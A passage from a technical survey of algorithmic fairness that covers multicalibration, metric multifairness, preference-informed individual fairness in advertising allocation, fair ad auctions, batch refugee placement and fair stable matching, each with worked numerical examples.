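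Okoroafor also proved that checking someone else's predictor can be harder than building a good one. The same group may get predictions that are too high at one value and too low at another, so an auditor looking for the worst group has to consider every combination of too high and too low across the predicted values. A predictor with 20 values has about a million combinations. For some collections of groups, no efficient method can approximate the answer unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An auditor can instead use a stricter criterion, **swap multicalibration**, which looks for the worst group separately at each predicted value. For the same predictor, this takes only 40 searches but needs more data. An auditor with a short list of groups can check each one.

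### Fairness over sets of pairs

The true probabilities also define a similarity metric, in which the distance between two people is the difference between their probabilities, |p_i − p_j|. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues saw multicalibration as a compromise between treating people fairly as groups and treating them fairly as individuals. Three of them, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, extended the idea to other metrics in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018). They assume that a designer can't learn the whole metric but can ask experts about a random sample of pairs.

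Let f(i) be the probability that person i gets a favorable decision. Their criterion, **metric multifairness**, starts with a collection of sets of pairs and requires, for every set in it,

average of |f(i) − f(j)| ≤ average of d(i, j) + τ

where both averages cover the pairs in that set and τ is a small tolerance. If each set contained a single pair, this would be individual fairness with a tolerance of τ.

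With larger sets, good treatment of some pairs can hide bad treatment of others. Suppose half the pairs in a set are at distance 0 and the other half at distance 0.6. The average distance is 0.3, so a system passes even if it treats the identical people 0.6 apart and the different people alike.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum give a similar warning about broad groups. If one ethnic group has much better credit on average than another, the average distance between their members is large. A lender could then favor everyone in the first group, even its unqualified members, over qualified members of the second. The collection therefore has to include sets that pair qualified people in one group with qualified people in the other.

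If it does, the criterion protects most of those people individually. For example, if the average distance in such a set is 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.02, so no more than a tenth of the pairs can differ by over 0.2. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which sets contain similar people, as long as those sets are in the collection.

The number of pairs that the experts must judge is roughly proportional to

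log(number of sets) / (γτ²)

where γ is now the share of all pairs that the smallest set contains. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of judgments, but adding more sets costs little. The experts' answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. The metric can also be arbitrarily complicated, because the algorithm never tries to reconstruct it.

In each round, the algorithm looks for a set that violates the fairness condition. If it finds one, it adjusts the decision rule to reduce the violation. Otherwise, it adjusts the rule to fit the data better. At the end, it averages the rules from the rounds in which it found no serious violation.

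Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies metric multifairness, so the difficulty is being both fair and accurate. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proved that an algorithm's predictions are almost useless unless it has a number of judgments at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of sets. A designer therefore can't use a small sample to guarantee fairness on every large set of pairs. Computing time is another limit. If secure cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule for every collection of sets, even with enough judgments.

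Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relax individual fairness differently. They assume that the designer knows the whole metric, and allow a small share α of all pairs to violate the condition

|f(i) − f(j)| ≤ d(i, j) + τ

This is **approximate metric-fairness**. Balcan and colleagues relax envy-freeness in the same way. With this relaxation, a rule that is approximately fair on a large enough sample is also approximately fair in the population. Rothblum and Yona constructed a task for which a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly fair rule that does much better than guessing. The task becomes manageable if a few violations are allowed.

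Approximate metric-fairness protects every group whose share of the population is much larger than α, even if nobody listed that group in advance. But it may leave a few people with no protection. With 1,000 people and α = 0.01, up to 4,995 of the 499,500 pairs may violate the condition. Any five people appear in only 4,985 pairs, so the system could treat five people unfairly relative to everyone else and still pass.

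| | Metric multifairness | Approximate metric-fairness |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Distances for a random sample of pairs | The whole metric |
| What may go wrong | Violations can cancel out within a set | A small share of pairs can fail badly |
| Who has protection | People in the listed sets, on average | Every group that is large enough, on average |

A designer can use approximate metric-fairness if there is a formula for the distance between people, such as the difference in their credit scores, but will usually have to settle for metric multifairness if experts must take the time to judge each distance. Like individual fairness, both criteria leave out what people want.

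### Accurate predictions, skewed advertisements

Multicalibration can prevent some skewed allocations. Suppose a website shows each visitor whichever of two advertisements they are more likely to click on. Women would click on an engineering job 4% of the time and on a shoe sale 3% of the time, but the site underestimates their interest in the job at 2% and shows them the sale. Once multicalibration corrects the estimate, women see the job. (Someone must have shown the job to enough women for the error to appear in the data.)

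Now suppose that the site already knows the true click rates, and that they are the same for all women and the same for all men:

| | Clicks on the job | Clicks on the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% | 6% |
| Men | 4% | 2% |

These predictions are exactly right for everyone, so they are multicalibrated on any collection of groups. The site shows every woman the sale and every man the job, even though women are just as likely as men to click on the job.

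Whether this is fair depends on how much visitors value seeing the job and the sale, which the table doesn't show. Suppose all the visitors are equally qualified, so the distance between any two is 0. If everyone values seeing the job at 1 and the sale at 0.1, and women click on the sale only to pass the time, then every woman envies every man, and the policy fails both envy-freeness and PIIF. If women instead value the sale at 1 and the job at 0.1, and men the other way around, everyone sees what they prefer and the policy passes both tests. The click rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by predicting clicks more accurately.

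The problem is which event the site predicts. It predicts clicks because it earns money from them, and Kim and colleagues showed in their work on PIIF how far a decision-maker's interests can diverge from those of the people it decides about. Multicalibration makes the site better at pursuing whatever goal it has.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfairness in the data. In some cases people need accurate predictions. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and a company that tests for it shouldn't lower their predicted risk to match everyone else's. It also shouldn't base the prediction on ancestry alone. But if a group has lower salaries because of past discrimination, denying its members mortgages based on an accurate prediction that they are less likely to repay will help keep them poor.

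### Predicting what people want

A designer could choose a better event to predict than clicks. The site might ask some visitors whether they were glad to have seen an advertisement, and predict their answers instead. Any preference-based criterion also faces the problem that estimates tend to be worse for minorities, and multicalibrated predictions of utility would help with this.

They would support claims about groups. Let G be the people who receive outcome X, and suppose that their estimated utilities û_i for X and for another outcome Y are each within α of the truth on average. Then

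average of [u_i(Y) − u_i(X)] ≤ average of [û_i(Y) − û_i(X)] + 2α

where the averages cover everyone in G. If the estimates show no envy on average toward the people who receive Y, the true average envy is at most 2α. This is close to group envy-freeness.

PIIF, though, is about individuals. Imagine 100 people for whom the site predicts a utility of 0.5 for both X and Y. Half of them value X at 1 and Y at 0, and the other half the reverse. The predictions are calibrated on this group, and the site could reasonably give all 100 people X. Their average envy toward someone who gets Y is then zero, but 50 of them have received an outcome they value at 0 when they value Y at 1. Multicalibration can help them only if some recorded attribute separates the two halves. If none does, the site could ask people which outcome they prefer.

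To check both estimates, the site would also have to give some of these people Y at random, because those who received X can't report how much they would have liked Y.

No published work seems to combine multicalibration with PIIF or envy-freeness, although Michael Kim and Guy Rothblum helped develop both multicalibration and PIIF. Existing results on envy with inaccurate preferences don't provide a way to combine them. For instance, Dang and colleagues derive their worst-case guarantees from a limit on the error in each person's value for each item, whereas multicalibration limits only average errors. A more realistic goal might be to relax PIIF so that it holds on average over many sets of pairs, as metric multifairness relaxes individual fairness.

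### One predictor for many purposes

A large literature studies how one predictor can serve many different utility functions, which sounds like what PIIF needs. The central idea is **omniprediction**, which Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced. Users with many different goals can use an omnipredictor, without retraining it, to make decisions almost as good as those of the best rule in some chosen class. A sufficiently multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor (Okoroafor; Ye and Li).

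For example, suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of a complication that a follow-up visit would prevent, and its clinics use the predictions to decide who gets a visit. One clinic considers preventing a complication worth ten visits, so it sees every patient with a risk above 10%. Another considers it worth only four visits, so it sees those with a risk above 25%. A patient with a 20% risk gets a visit from the first clinic but not the second, although both use the same predictions.

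Omniprediction also needs less data than multicalibration. Okoroafor reports that with methods published in 2025, halving the error takes about four times as much data for an omnipredictor, compared with eight times for multicalibration. Researchers have since extended the idea to "panpredictors", which are meant to serve any goal and any later prediction task.

When more than two things can happen, full calibration becomes impractical. A predictor of ten possible diagnoses gives ten probabilities, and checking whether all of them are right together can take a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. **Utility calibration** checks only what matters for particular decisions. If u(p, y) is the utility of acting on prediction p when y turns out to be true, the predicted utility is

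μ(p) = Σ p_y · u(p, y)

The average utility people actually obtain should match the average predicted utility μ among the cases where μ falls in any given range. One can also require this match within each group in a collection. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, attribute this approach to recent work by Hegazy and colleagues. They add that if the utility calibration error is small, a user can gain little by rescaling the predicted utilities without changing their order.

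Futami and colleagues also found that errors can cancel out. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 for one type of infection and 0 otherwise. A model predicts that a patient has an infection with probability 0.4 and that half of such infections are treatable, so the predicted utility is 0.2. If the chance of infection is really 0.5 and 40% of infections are treatable, the true utility is also 0.2, even though both estimates were wrong. The errors don't affect the treatment decision, but they could affect the decision to isolate the patient, which depends on the chance of infection. Futami and colleagues therefore test each step's contribution separately.

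In this work, the utility is usually that of whoever uses the predictions. Omniprediction serves each of the hospital's clinics well, even though their goals differ. But the patient with a 20% risk may want the visit badly or dread it, and neither clinic's threshold depends on which. Similarly, an omnipredictor could serve a thousand advertisers perfectly while people see advertisements they don't want.

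The same methods can serve the people affected when the value of an outcome depends partly on an uncertain event. Suppose a careers office predicts that a student has a 20% chance of a job offer after an interview with X and a 50% chance after one with Y. A student who values a job at X at 1 and a job at Y at 0.5 should prefer the interview with Y, which is worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, to the one with X, which is worth 0.2 · 1 = 0.2. Another student with the same chances also values a job at X at 1 but a job at Y at only 0.3. This student should prefer the interview with X, because the one with Y is worth only 0.15.

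If Y actually makes offers to 80% of students like the second one, the interview with Y is worth 0.24 to that student, and the office has steered the student to the wrong employer. Multicalibration can correct this kind of error if the collection includes a group of students like this. It can't provide the values of 1 and 0.3, which the office still has to get from the student.

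## Computing a fair allocation, with advertising as the worked case

Once a designer has distances and utilities, they can look for the best policy that satisfies PIIF. Kim and colleagues showed how to write PIIF as the constraints of a linear program if people have expected utilities or compare lotteries by stochastic domination. In a linear program, the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software can solve programs with millions of unknowns.

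Take a website that shows each visitor one advertisement. Let π_i(c) be the probability that visitor i sees advertisement c, and b_i(c) what the site earns by showing it. The site wants to maximize

Σ_i Σ_c b_i(c) · π_i(c)

PIIF requires a suitable alternative allocation for each comparison between i and another visitor j. The program looks for the policy and the alternatives together, by treating the probabilities in each alternative, p_ij(c), as further unknowns. Every ordered pair of visitors adds two constraints:

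- The alternative is close enough to what j gets: ½ Σ_c |p_ij(c) − π_j(c)| ≤ d(i, j)
- Visitor i likes their real allocation at least as much as the alternative: Σ_c u_i(c) · π_i(c) ≥ Σ_c u_i(c) · p_ij(c)

The probabilities in each allocation and each alternative must also be at least 0 and add up to 1. Absolute values are not weighted sums, so the program replaces each one with a new unknown, z_ij(c), that must be at least as large as both p_ij(c) − π_j(c) and π_j(c) − p_ij(c). Half the sum of these unknowns may not exceed d(i, j).

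If visitor i has supplied only a ranking, c_1, c_2 and so on from best to worst, stochastic domination replaces the second constraint with one inequality for each rank r:

π_i(c_1) + … + π_i(c_r) ≥ p_ij(c_1) + … + p_ij(c_r)

The designer can add other linear constraints, such as a welfare floor or a limit on how many people can get an outcome. The objective can also be something other than revenue, since Kim and colleagues' result covers minimizing any convex function. Efficient methods exist for that too.

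The most a site can earn under PIIF depends on its visitors' preferences. Suppose two visitors are at distance 0.2, and the site earns one cent if the first sees advertisement A, one cent if the second sees B, and nothing otherwise. Under individual fairness, the most it can expect is 1.2 cents, for example by always showing A to the first visitor and showing B to the second 20% of the time. If the first visitor prefers A and the second prefers B, PIIF lets the site earn the full two cents. If both prefer A, the limit under PIIF is also 1.2 cents.

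### When the program is too large

The number of unknowns grows as a polynomial in the number of people and outcomes, which computer scientists usually count as efficient. It can still be far too large:

| | 3 people, 3 outcomes | 10,000 people, 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the policy | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| Probabilities in the alternatives | 18 | 9,999,000,000 |
| Unknowns for absolute values | 18 | 9,999,000,000 |
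| Total unknowns | 45 | 19,999,000,000 |
| Distance and preference inequalities | 48 | 20,197,980,000 |

Storing one eight-byte number for each unknown in the larger program would take 160 gigabytes, before any calculation. Most of the burden comes from comparing everyone with everyone else. The program that Dwork and colleagues wrote for individual fairness includes no alternatives, but it would still need about five billion unknowns here.

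The PIIF program is smaller if every distance is 0 or 1, because PIIF is then just envy-freeness within each cluster and the program needs no alternatives. With 10,000 people in 100 equal clusters, it has a million unknowns and 990,000 comparisons. If people have given rankings, the designer can compare their chances of getting one of their top r choices. This also removes the alternatives but still leaves 9.9 billion inequalities.

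The designer can also group people into types with the same qualifications, preferences and value to the decision-maker, because averaging the lotteries within a type changes neither the objective nor the fairness of the policy. If the 10,000 people fall into 200 types, the program needs about eight million unknowns.

### Preferences the program can't handle

The averaging step works because, with expected utilities, a mixture of two policies that satisfy PIIF also satisfies it. This property makes the program tractable, but it can fail when people prefer variety. Suppose visitor i likes a month of job advertisements exactly as much as a month of travel advertisements, but would rather have half of each. Visitor j is at distance 0 from i. If i gets only jobs, i doesn't envy j whether j gets only jobs or only travel. But if we average those two policies, i still gets only jobs while j gets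 half of each, so i envies j.

Kim and colleagues say their theorem does not cover preferences that involve variety, substitutes or complements, and they leave open whether efficient methods exist for these. For example, someone might want exactly one of two similar offers, or might have no use for a hotel offer without a flight.

### A separate metric for each campaign

So far, one metric has covered every outcome, which suits a career expo for software developers but not a website that advertises both jobs and toys. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, gave each task its own metric. An advertising campaign is one such task. Their criterion, **multiple-task fairness**, requires for every pair of people and every campaign c

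|π_i(c) − π_j(c)| ≤ d_c(i, j)

Kim and colleagues illustrate its drawback with two ad campaigns, one for a well-paid technology job and one for children's toys. A parent and a non-parent with equal qualifications should be at distance 0 for the job, but they can be far apart for toys. If the non-parent sees the job ad 90% of the time, the parent must too. That leaves at most 10% for the toy ad, even if the parent is looking for toys.

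**Multiple-task PIIF** requires instead that for every i and j there is one alternative p such that

|p(c) − π_j(c)| ≤ d_c(i, j) for every campaign c, and i likes π_i at least as well as p.

Suppose a parent values seeing the toy ad at 1 and the job ad at 0.6, and the site may leave the space empty. The worst permitted alternative is a 90% chance of the job ad and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.54 to this parent. The toy ad is worth more, so the site may show this parent only toys. For a parent who values the job ad at 1 and the toy ad at 0.2, the same alternative is worth 0.9, so the site cannot assume that all parents want toys.

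The same kind of linear program finds the best policy, but it is about half the size because each campaign's limit is a pair of inequalities and needs no unknowns for absolute values.

### Fair advertisers, unfair competition

A platform can't meet these criteria just by checking each advertiser. Suppose the toy company bids for parents 80% of the time and for non-parents 10% of the time, which the toy metric allows. The employer bids for everyone 50% of the time, independently of the toy company. Each advertiser's bidding is fair on its own. If the toy company wins whenever both bid, the employer reaches 10% of parents and 45% of non-parents, although the two groups are equally qualified.

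Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any tie-breaking rule, some pair of individually fair advertisers will violate multiple-task fairness when they compete.

Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, draws one campaign at random, without looking at the visitor, and lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. Here is what happens if each campaign has an even chance of being drawn:

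| | Toys | Job | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, open competition | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Non-parents, open competition | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Parents, random draw | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Non-parents, random draw | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The job now reaches both groups equally. But the site shows far fewer advertisements, and parents who want toys see them half as often.

Correcting the result group by group can hide the problem. Suppose 60% of qualified men see a job advertisement, and a seller of household goods always outbids the employer to reach new mothers, who make up 40% of qualified women. The employer can achieve statistical parity by showing the advertisement to all the other qualified women, who make up the remaining 60%, but no new mother sees it. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the employer may not even be allowed to record who is a parent.

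Fair decisions can also add up to an unfair result within a single task. If one student has a 20% chance of admission at each of five colleges and another has a 10% chance, and the colleges decide independently, their chances of getting into at least one are 67% and 41%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points at each college to 26 overall. Dwork and Ilvento therefore advise deciding which outcome matters, such as admission to at least one college, before measuring fairness.

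### What individual fairness costs with many campaigns

In a single task, individual fairness does the most damage when everyone counts as alike. One might hope that separate metrics would avoid this, especially if people count as similar for a campaign exactly when they benefit from it similarly:

d_c(i, j) = |u_i(c) − u_j(c)|

Kim and colleagues proved that even then, the best policy overall can have nearly |C| times the welfare of the best individually fair policy, where |C| is the number of campaigns.

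With two campaigns, suppose that everyone values a general advertisement at 1. A tenth of people value a targeted one at 10, and nobody else has any use for it. If everyone sees their favorite, average welfare is

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.9

This policy satisfies multiple-task PIIF. But everyone is at distance 0 for the general advertisement, so under multiple-task fairness they must all see it with the same probability, α. The tenth who want the targeted advertisement can then see it with probability at most 1 − α, and average welfare is at most

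α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0.1 · 10 = 1

whatever α is. The site has to choose between serving the tenth and serving everybody else.

Adding campaigns for ever smaller groups increases the loss. Suppose a third campaign is worth 100 to a tenth of the targeted group, and these people value the other two campaigns as the rest of that group does. The best possible average welfare is then 2.8, but multiple-task fairness still limits it to 1. If each group is instead a hundredth the size of the one before and values its own campaign 100 times as much as the previous one, the best average rises to 2.98 and the limit stays at 1.

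RandomizeThenClassify is therefore the best possible method in the worst case, even though it looks wasteful. Choosing each campaign equally often guarantees 1/|C| of the best achievable welfare, and no individually fair policy can guarantee more.

The losses are this large only because some people benefit far more than others. Suppose we rescale utilities in the two-campaign case so that everyone's favorite is worth 1. The tenth who prefer the specialized advertisement then value the general one at 0.1, and showing the general one to everyone achieves an average utility of 0.91 out of a possible 1. The theorem is a good reason to avoid multiple-task fairness when a few people urgently need a specialized offer, but we can infer little from it about how much a typical visitor loses.

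### Letting users choose their categories

Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, found the same conflict from the platform's side. An example has nine advertisers and ten users. Nine of the users are specialists, who each interest a different advertiser, and the tenth, Jack, interests all nine. Each advertiser bids 1 for its specialist and 1 for Jack, so the ten users could bring in bids worth 10. Under multiple-task fairness, a specialist can't see their advertisement more often than Jack sees it. Jack has only one space to fill, so his probabilities of seeing the nine advertisements add up to at most 1, and so do the specialists' probabilities of seeing their own. The platform therefore gets bids worth at most 2, and Jack doesn't benefit from the loss of the other 8.

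Their solution asks much less of users than PIIF. Each user i names a set S_i of categories, such as jobs or credit cards, perhaps on a profile page. The platform must then ensure that for every other user j

Σ π_i(c) ≥ Σ π_j(c), where both sums cover the categories in S_i.

In words, nobody sees more of what i asked for than i does. The platform needs no utilities and no metric for this guarantee.

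It can be expensive, though. Suppose the platform gives a shoe seller, the highest bidder, 90% of one user's views. The next user names shoes, but a car company bids the most for that user. The platform must now give shoes at least 90% again, even if the shoe seller bids nothing, leaving at most 10% for the car company. To avoid this, the platform has to give the highest bidders smaller shares from the start. Chawla and colleagues proved that if users may name up to C categories, a platform that doesn't know who will arrive next can guarantee itself only 1/(C + 1) of the total of the highest bids. That is half if users name one category and a quarter if they name three. If the platform lets other users see up to twice as much of a person's chosen category as that person does, the guarantee with one category rises to two thirds.

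If users instead click only on advertisements in the categories they named, the platform loses nothing by ignoring all other bids. It can show each user the highest-bidding advertisement in their categories, and no user will envy another.

The guarantee covers only what users have named, so someone who never fills in the profile has no protection. Like envy-freeness, it also doesn't account for qualifications. Chawla and colleagues reply that an advertiser can bid zero for people it doesn't want, and that someone unqualified for a job may still want to hear about training.

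A user who asks for "jobs" may still see only badly paid ones. Multiple-task fairness only weakly protects against this, because it limits the difference between users for each advertisement separately. If Alice sees each of ten well-paid jobs 5 percentage points less often than Bob, she sees well-paid jobs 50 points less often in total. Chawla and colleagues therefore require the mix of advertisements within a category to be close in total variation distance for similar users. If Alice and Bob are equally qualified, well-paid jobs must make up the same share of the jobs each of them sees, even if Alice sees jobs twice as often because Bob also asked for cars.

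### Deciding one visitor at a time

The linear program needs everyone's data at once, but a website has to choose an advertisement as soon as a visitor arrives. Kim and colleagues left an online version of PIIF to future work. Researchers who study advertising auctions have instead looked for rules that are fair to each visitor without reference to the others.

The usual rule, that the highest bid wins, is a poor starting point. If advertisers A and B bid $5.10 and $5.00 for Alice, and $5.00 and $5.10 for Bob, Alice sees only A's advertisement and Bob sees only B's. Giving each advertiser a probability in proportion to its bid would reduce the difference in how often Alice and Bob see each advertisement to about one percentage point. But this rule loses much of the value of the highest bid when there are many low bids. With one bid of $1 and a hundred of 10 cents, the highest bidder wins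 only 9% of the time, and the average winning bid is 18 cents.

*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) proposes a rule that first gives every advertiser a probability of 1 of winning, then lowers these probabilities until they total 1, taking more from those who bid less. In the simplest version, the amount taken is inversely proportional to the bid. The $1 bidder in the example then wins 90% of the time, and the average winning bid is 91 cents. This version achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible value, however many advertisers there are. If every advertiser's bids for two users are within 5% of each other, the users' chances of seeing any given advertisement differ by at most 9.3 percentage points.

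The platform doesn't need a similarity metric because it uses the bids instead, so someone else must check the bids. If employers bid less for women, the auction will carry that difference over into who sees the advertisements. The rule also protects users only within each advertisement, so small differences can add up across many advertisements for well-paid jobs.

Chawla and Jagadeesan tested the rule on Yahoo search auctions from 2002 and 2003. When the highest bid won, at least 30% of pairs with similar bids had completely different results. Their rule removed most of the difference and kept over 90% of the optimal value for a wide range of settings. The "users" in this test were search keywords, so the test shows that close bids often produce different winners, but not how often similar people get different results.

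None of this allows for differences in taste. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg, 2022) extends the rule to pages with several advertisements and lets the result depend on click rates. Suppose Alice and Bob are worth the same per click to every advertiser, but click on different things. If we rank the advertisements by how much likelier Alice is than Bob to click on them, then for any cutoff in the ranking, she is at least as likely as he is to see an advertisement above it. Like PIIF, this lets treatment differ in the direction of people's preferences, but it works only as well as clicks measure what people want.

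*Optimal Traffic Allocation for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2025) studies the same auctions but protects advertisers instead of users. It balances efficiency against how evenly views are divided among advertisers.

### Deciding in batches

A decision that can wait a week allows a compromise between planning for everyone and planning for one person. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, study refugee families who arrive in batches and need places in host communities with limited room. Their algorithm sets a price on room in each community and repeats three steps:

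1. Choose lotteries for the current batch that maximize expected employment minus the price of the room used, subject to a fairness constraint.
2. Draw each family's place from its lottery.
3. Raise the price of communities that are filling faster than planned, and lower the others.

Under the fairness constraint, two families' expected chances of employment can differ by at most the distance between the families divided by a number γ, so a larger γ is stricter. En and colleagues proved that the algorithm's total shortfall, compared with planning for all the batches in advance, grows no faster than the square root of the number of batches. Quadrupling the number of batches therefore roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per batch.

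The simulation used survey data on 3,674 refugee families and six locations in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. At γ = 1, the best fair policy with full advance knowledge kept 98% of the employment achievable without the fairness constraint, and at γ = 4 it kept 73%. The batch algorithm achieved roughly 90% or more of what that policy did under the same constraint. An algorithm with no fairness constraint left a significant share of families with almost no chance of work.

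These chances of employment are a model's predictions, and the families' own wishes play no part. A family that would accept a lower chance of work to live near relatives can't say so. A designer could use PIIF with batches instead. The 50 batches in the simulation had about 73 families each, and with six locations the PIIF program for one batch would have about 64,000 unknowns and be easy to solve.

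As a compromise, the constraint applies only within a batch. Two identical families who arrive a week apart are not guaranteed similar treatment, and the second may find the best places full. Larger batches would protect more pairs of families, but everyone would wait longer for a home.

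## Allocating scarce places when both sides have preferences

The host communities in the refugee simulation had limited room but no say in which families they received. Hospitals that train new doctors also have few places, but they choose whom to train. This adds a constraint, because a hospital and a doctor who prefer each other to their assigned matches can ignore the allocation and make their own arrangement.

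For simplicity, suppose there are as many hospitals as doctors and each hospital has one place. A **matching** assigns each doctor to a different hospital. A doctor and a hospital form a **blocking pair** if each prefers the other to their current match, and a matching is **stable** if it has no blocking pairs.

### The Gale-Shapley algorithm

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists, however the two sides rank each other. When the doctors propose, their algorithm works like this:

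1. A doctor without a place proposes to their favorite among the hospitals that haven't rejected them.
2. A hospital with no doctor accepts for the time being. A hospital that already has one keeps whichever of the two it prefers and rejects the other.
3. Repeat until every doctor has a place.

No doctor proposes to the same hospital twice, so n doctors make at most n² proposals. The result is stable because any hospital a doctor prefers to their final match has rejected them for someone it liked better. It may have switched doctors since, but only to one it liked even more.

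When doctors propose, each doctor gets the best hospital they could have in any stable matching, while each hospital gets the worst doctor it could have. If the hospitals propose, the advantage is reversed. *Fair Stable Matching* (Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that seeks a compromise between the two sides by finding the stable matching with the highest product of everyone's utilities, where each participant's utility depends on how highly they rank their match. Its running time grows with about the fourth power of the size of the market, so doubling the market makes it take about 16 times as long. But balancing the interests of doctors and hospitals doesn't ensure that two equally qualified doctors fare equally well.

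### Fair hospitals, unfair result

Karni and colleagues showed that Gale-Shapley can treat equals unfairly even when every hospital is fair. In their example, doctors i1 and i2 are equally qualified, so the distance between them is 0, and doctor j is at distance 1 from both.

| Doctor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | A | B | C |
| i2 | A | C | B |
| j | C | A | B |

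Hospital A prefers j to i1 and i2, while B and C prefer either i1 or i2 to j. Every hospital ranks i1 and i2 equally. The algorithm needs a strict ranking, so each hospital tosses a coin to decide which of the two to rank higher.

Suppose A's coin favors i2. Doctors i1 and i2 both propose to A, which keeps i2, and j gets C. Doctor i1 then proposes to B and gets it.

Now suppose the coin favors i1. This time A rejects i2, who proposes to C. Hospital C prefers i2 to j, so it rejects j, who proposes to A. Hospital A prefers j to i1, so i1 loses the place and ends up at B again.

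| | i1 | i2 | j |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's coin favors i1 | B | C | A |
| A's coin favors i2 | B | A | C |

Both doctors want A most, but i2 gets it half the time and i1 never does. When i1 wins the toss, i2 goes to C, which sends j to A, so i1 still doesn't get A. The unfairness comes from how the decisions combine, as it does with advertisers whose bids are fair only when considered separately.

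This violates PIIF under the test for rankings, because i2's lottery would give i1 a higher chance of getting their first choice. However, i1 always gets their second choice, B. If i1 values A at 1 and C at 0, i1 envies i2 only if they value B at less than 0.5.

In a second example, Karni and colleagues let the hospitals propose in a market with four doctors. Two equally qualified doctors each get hospital A half the time. The rest of the time, the first doctor gets their third choice, and the second gets a hospital that the first doctor ranks second. The first doctor would therefore prefer the second's lottery, however strong or weak the first doctor's preferences are.

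### Offering shares of probability

To repair the algorithm, Karni and colleagues have doctors propose shares of probability. Each doctor starts with a probability of 1 to place. In each round:

1. Every doctor offers all their unplaced probability to their favorite among the hospitals that haven't rejected any of it.
2. Each hospital combines the new offers with what it already holds and fills its place from the class of doctors it ranks highest, then the next. Within a class, it takes equal amounts from everyone until they run out or the place is full.
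3. The hospital returns whatever is left over, and those doctors try the next hospital on their lists.

Suppose three equally qualified doctors offer a hospital with one place probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.2. The hospital accepts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The third doctor has no reason to envy the other two, because a doctor ends up with a smaller share than someone equally qualified only if the rest of their probability is at hospitals they prefer.

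Here is what happens in the example with i1, i2 and j:

| After round | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ i1, ½ i2 | empty | j |
| 2 | ½ i1, ½ i2 | ½ i1 | ½ i2, ½ j |
| 3 | ¼ i1, ¼ i2, ½ j | ½ i1 | ½ i2, ½ j |
| 4 | ¼ i1, ¼ i2, ½ j | ¾ i1 | ¾ i2, ¼ j |
| In the limit | j | i1 | i2 |

The unplaced probability halves every two rounds but never reaches zero, so the algorithm stops when it is at most a small number τ and distributes the remaining probability wherever there is room. A standard method then turns the shares into a lottery over complete matchings, so that no hospital ends up with two doctors.

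The chance of a blocking pair is at most τ, and the lottery satisfies PIIF if one adds 2τ to every distance. With n doctors, the algorithm needs fewer than n²/τ rounds. For 100 doctors and τ = 0.01, that limit is a million rounds, although the example above needs only 14.

In another version, hospitals offer shares to whole classes, and the members of each class divide them. All members take probability at the same speed, each from their favorite hospital that still has some left, and move on to their next favorite when it runs out. This version satisfies PIIF exactly.

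In ordinary Gale-Shapley, doctors do best when they propose. Karni and colleagues conclude that this no longer holds under their repair, but their example doesn't quite establish it. In the example, two of the three doctors have a higher chance of getting their first choice when the hospitals propose, but a lower chance of getting one of their top two (75% instead of 83%). Whether they are better off depends on how much they value their second choice.

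#### What equality costs here

The repair doesn't help i1, who still gets B. It harms i2, who loses any chance of A, and j, who loses any chance of C. The hospitals gain, because A and C now always get a doctor from the class they prefer.

No other fair and stable lottery would give i2 a chance of A. Suppose i1 has A. There are then two possibilities:

- Doctor i2 has B and j has C, in which case i2 and C form a blocking pair.
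- Doctor i2 has C and j has B, in which case j and A form one.

A stable lottery therefore never gives A to i1, so a fair one can't give it to i2 either. If the designer gave up stability, i1 and i2 could have equal chances of A and B while j always had C. But whenever i2 was at B, i2 and C would prefer each other to their assigned matches.

### Unfair rankings and graded distances

The guarantee requires every distance to be 0 or 1 and each hospital to rank the resulting classes without distinguishing between doctors in the same class. Karni and colleagues suggest that hospitals could rank students only by specialization, but even this would give hospitals more influence than they had in Israel, where the rules didn't let them rank medical students.

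If hospitals rank doctors unfairly, stability can require discrimination. When all doctors have the same favorite hospital and it prefers one ethnic group, a stable matching must give its place to a member of that group. Karni and colleagues therefore ignore a blocking pair if its doctor is in the same class as the hospital's current doctor, so a hospital can no longer demand to replace a doctor with an equal.

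Even with this weaker requirement, a round-by-round algorithm can fail. Suppose i and j are equals, k and l are equals, and hospital A ranks them j, k, i, l. In the first round, only i and k propose to A. What A should do depends on who comes later:

- If j and l also propose, the best fair result for A is to have i and j half the time each, so it must keep at least half of i's offer.
- If they don't, A should take k for certain and reject i.

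Hospital A can't tell which case it is in. Karni and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this kind always finds a fair and stable matching, whichever side proposes. An algorithm that uses all the rankings at once might still succeed.

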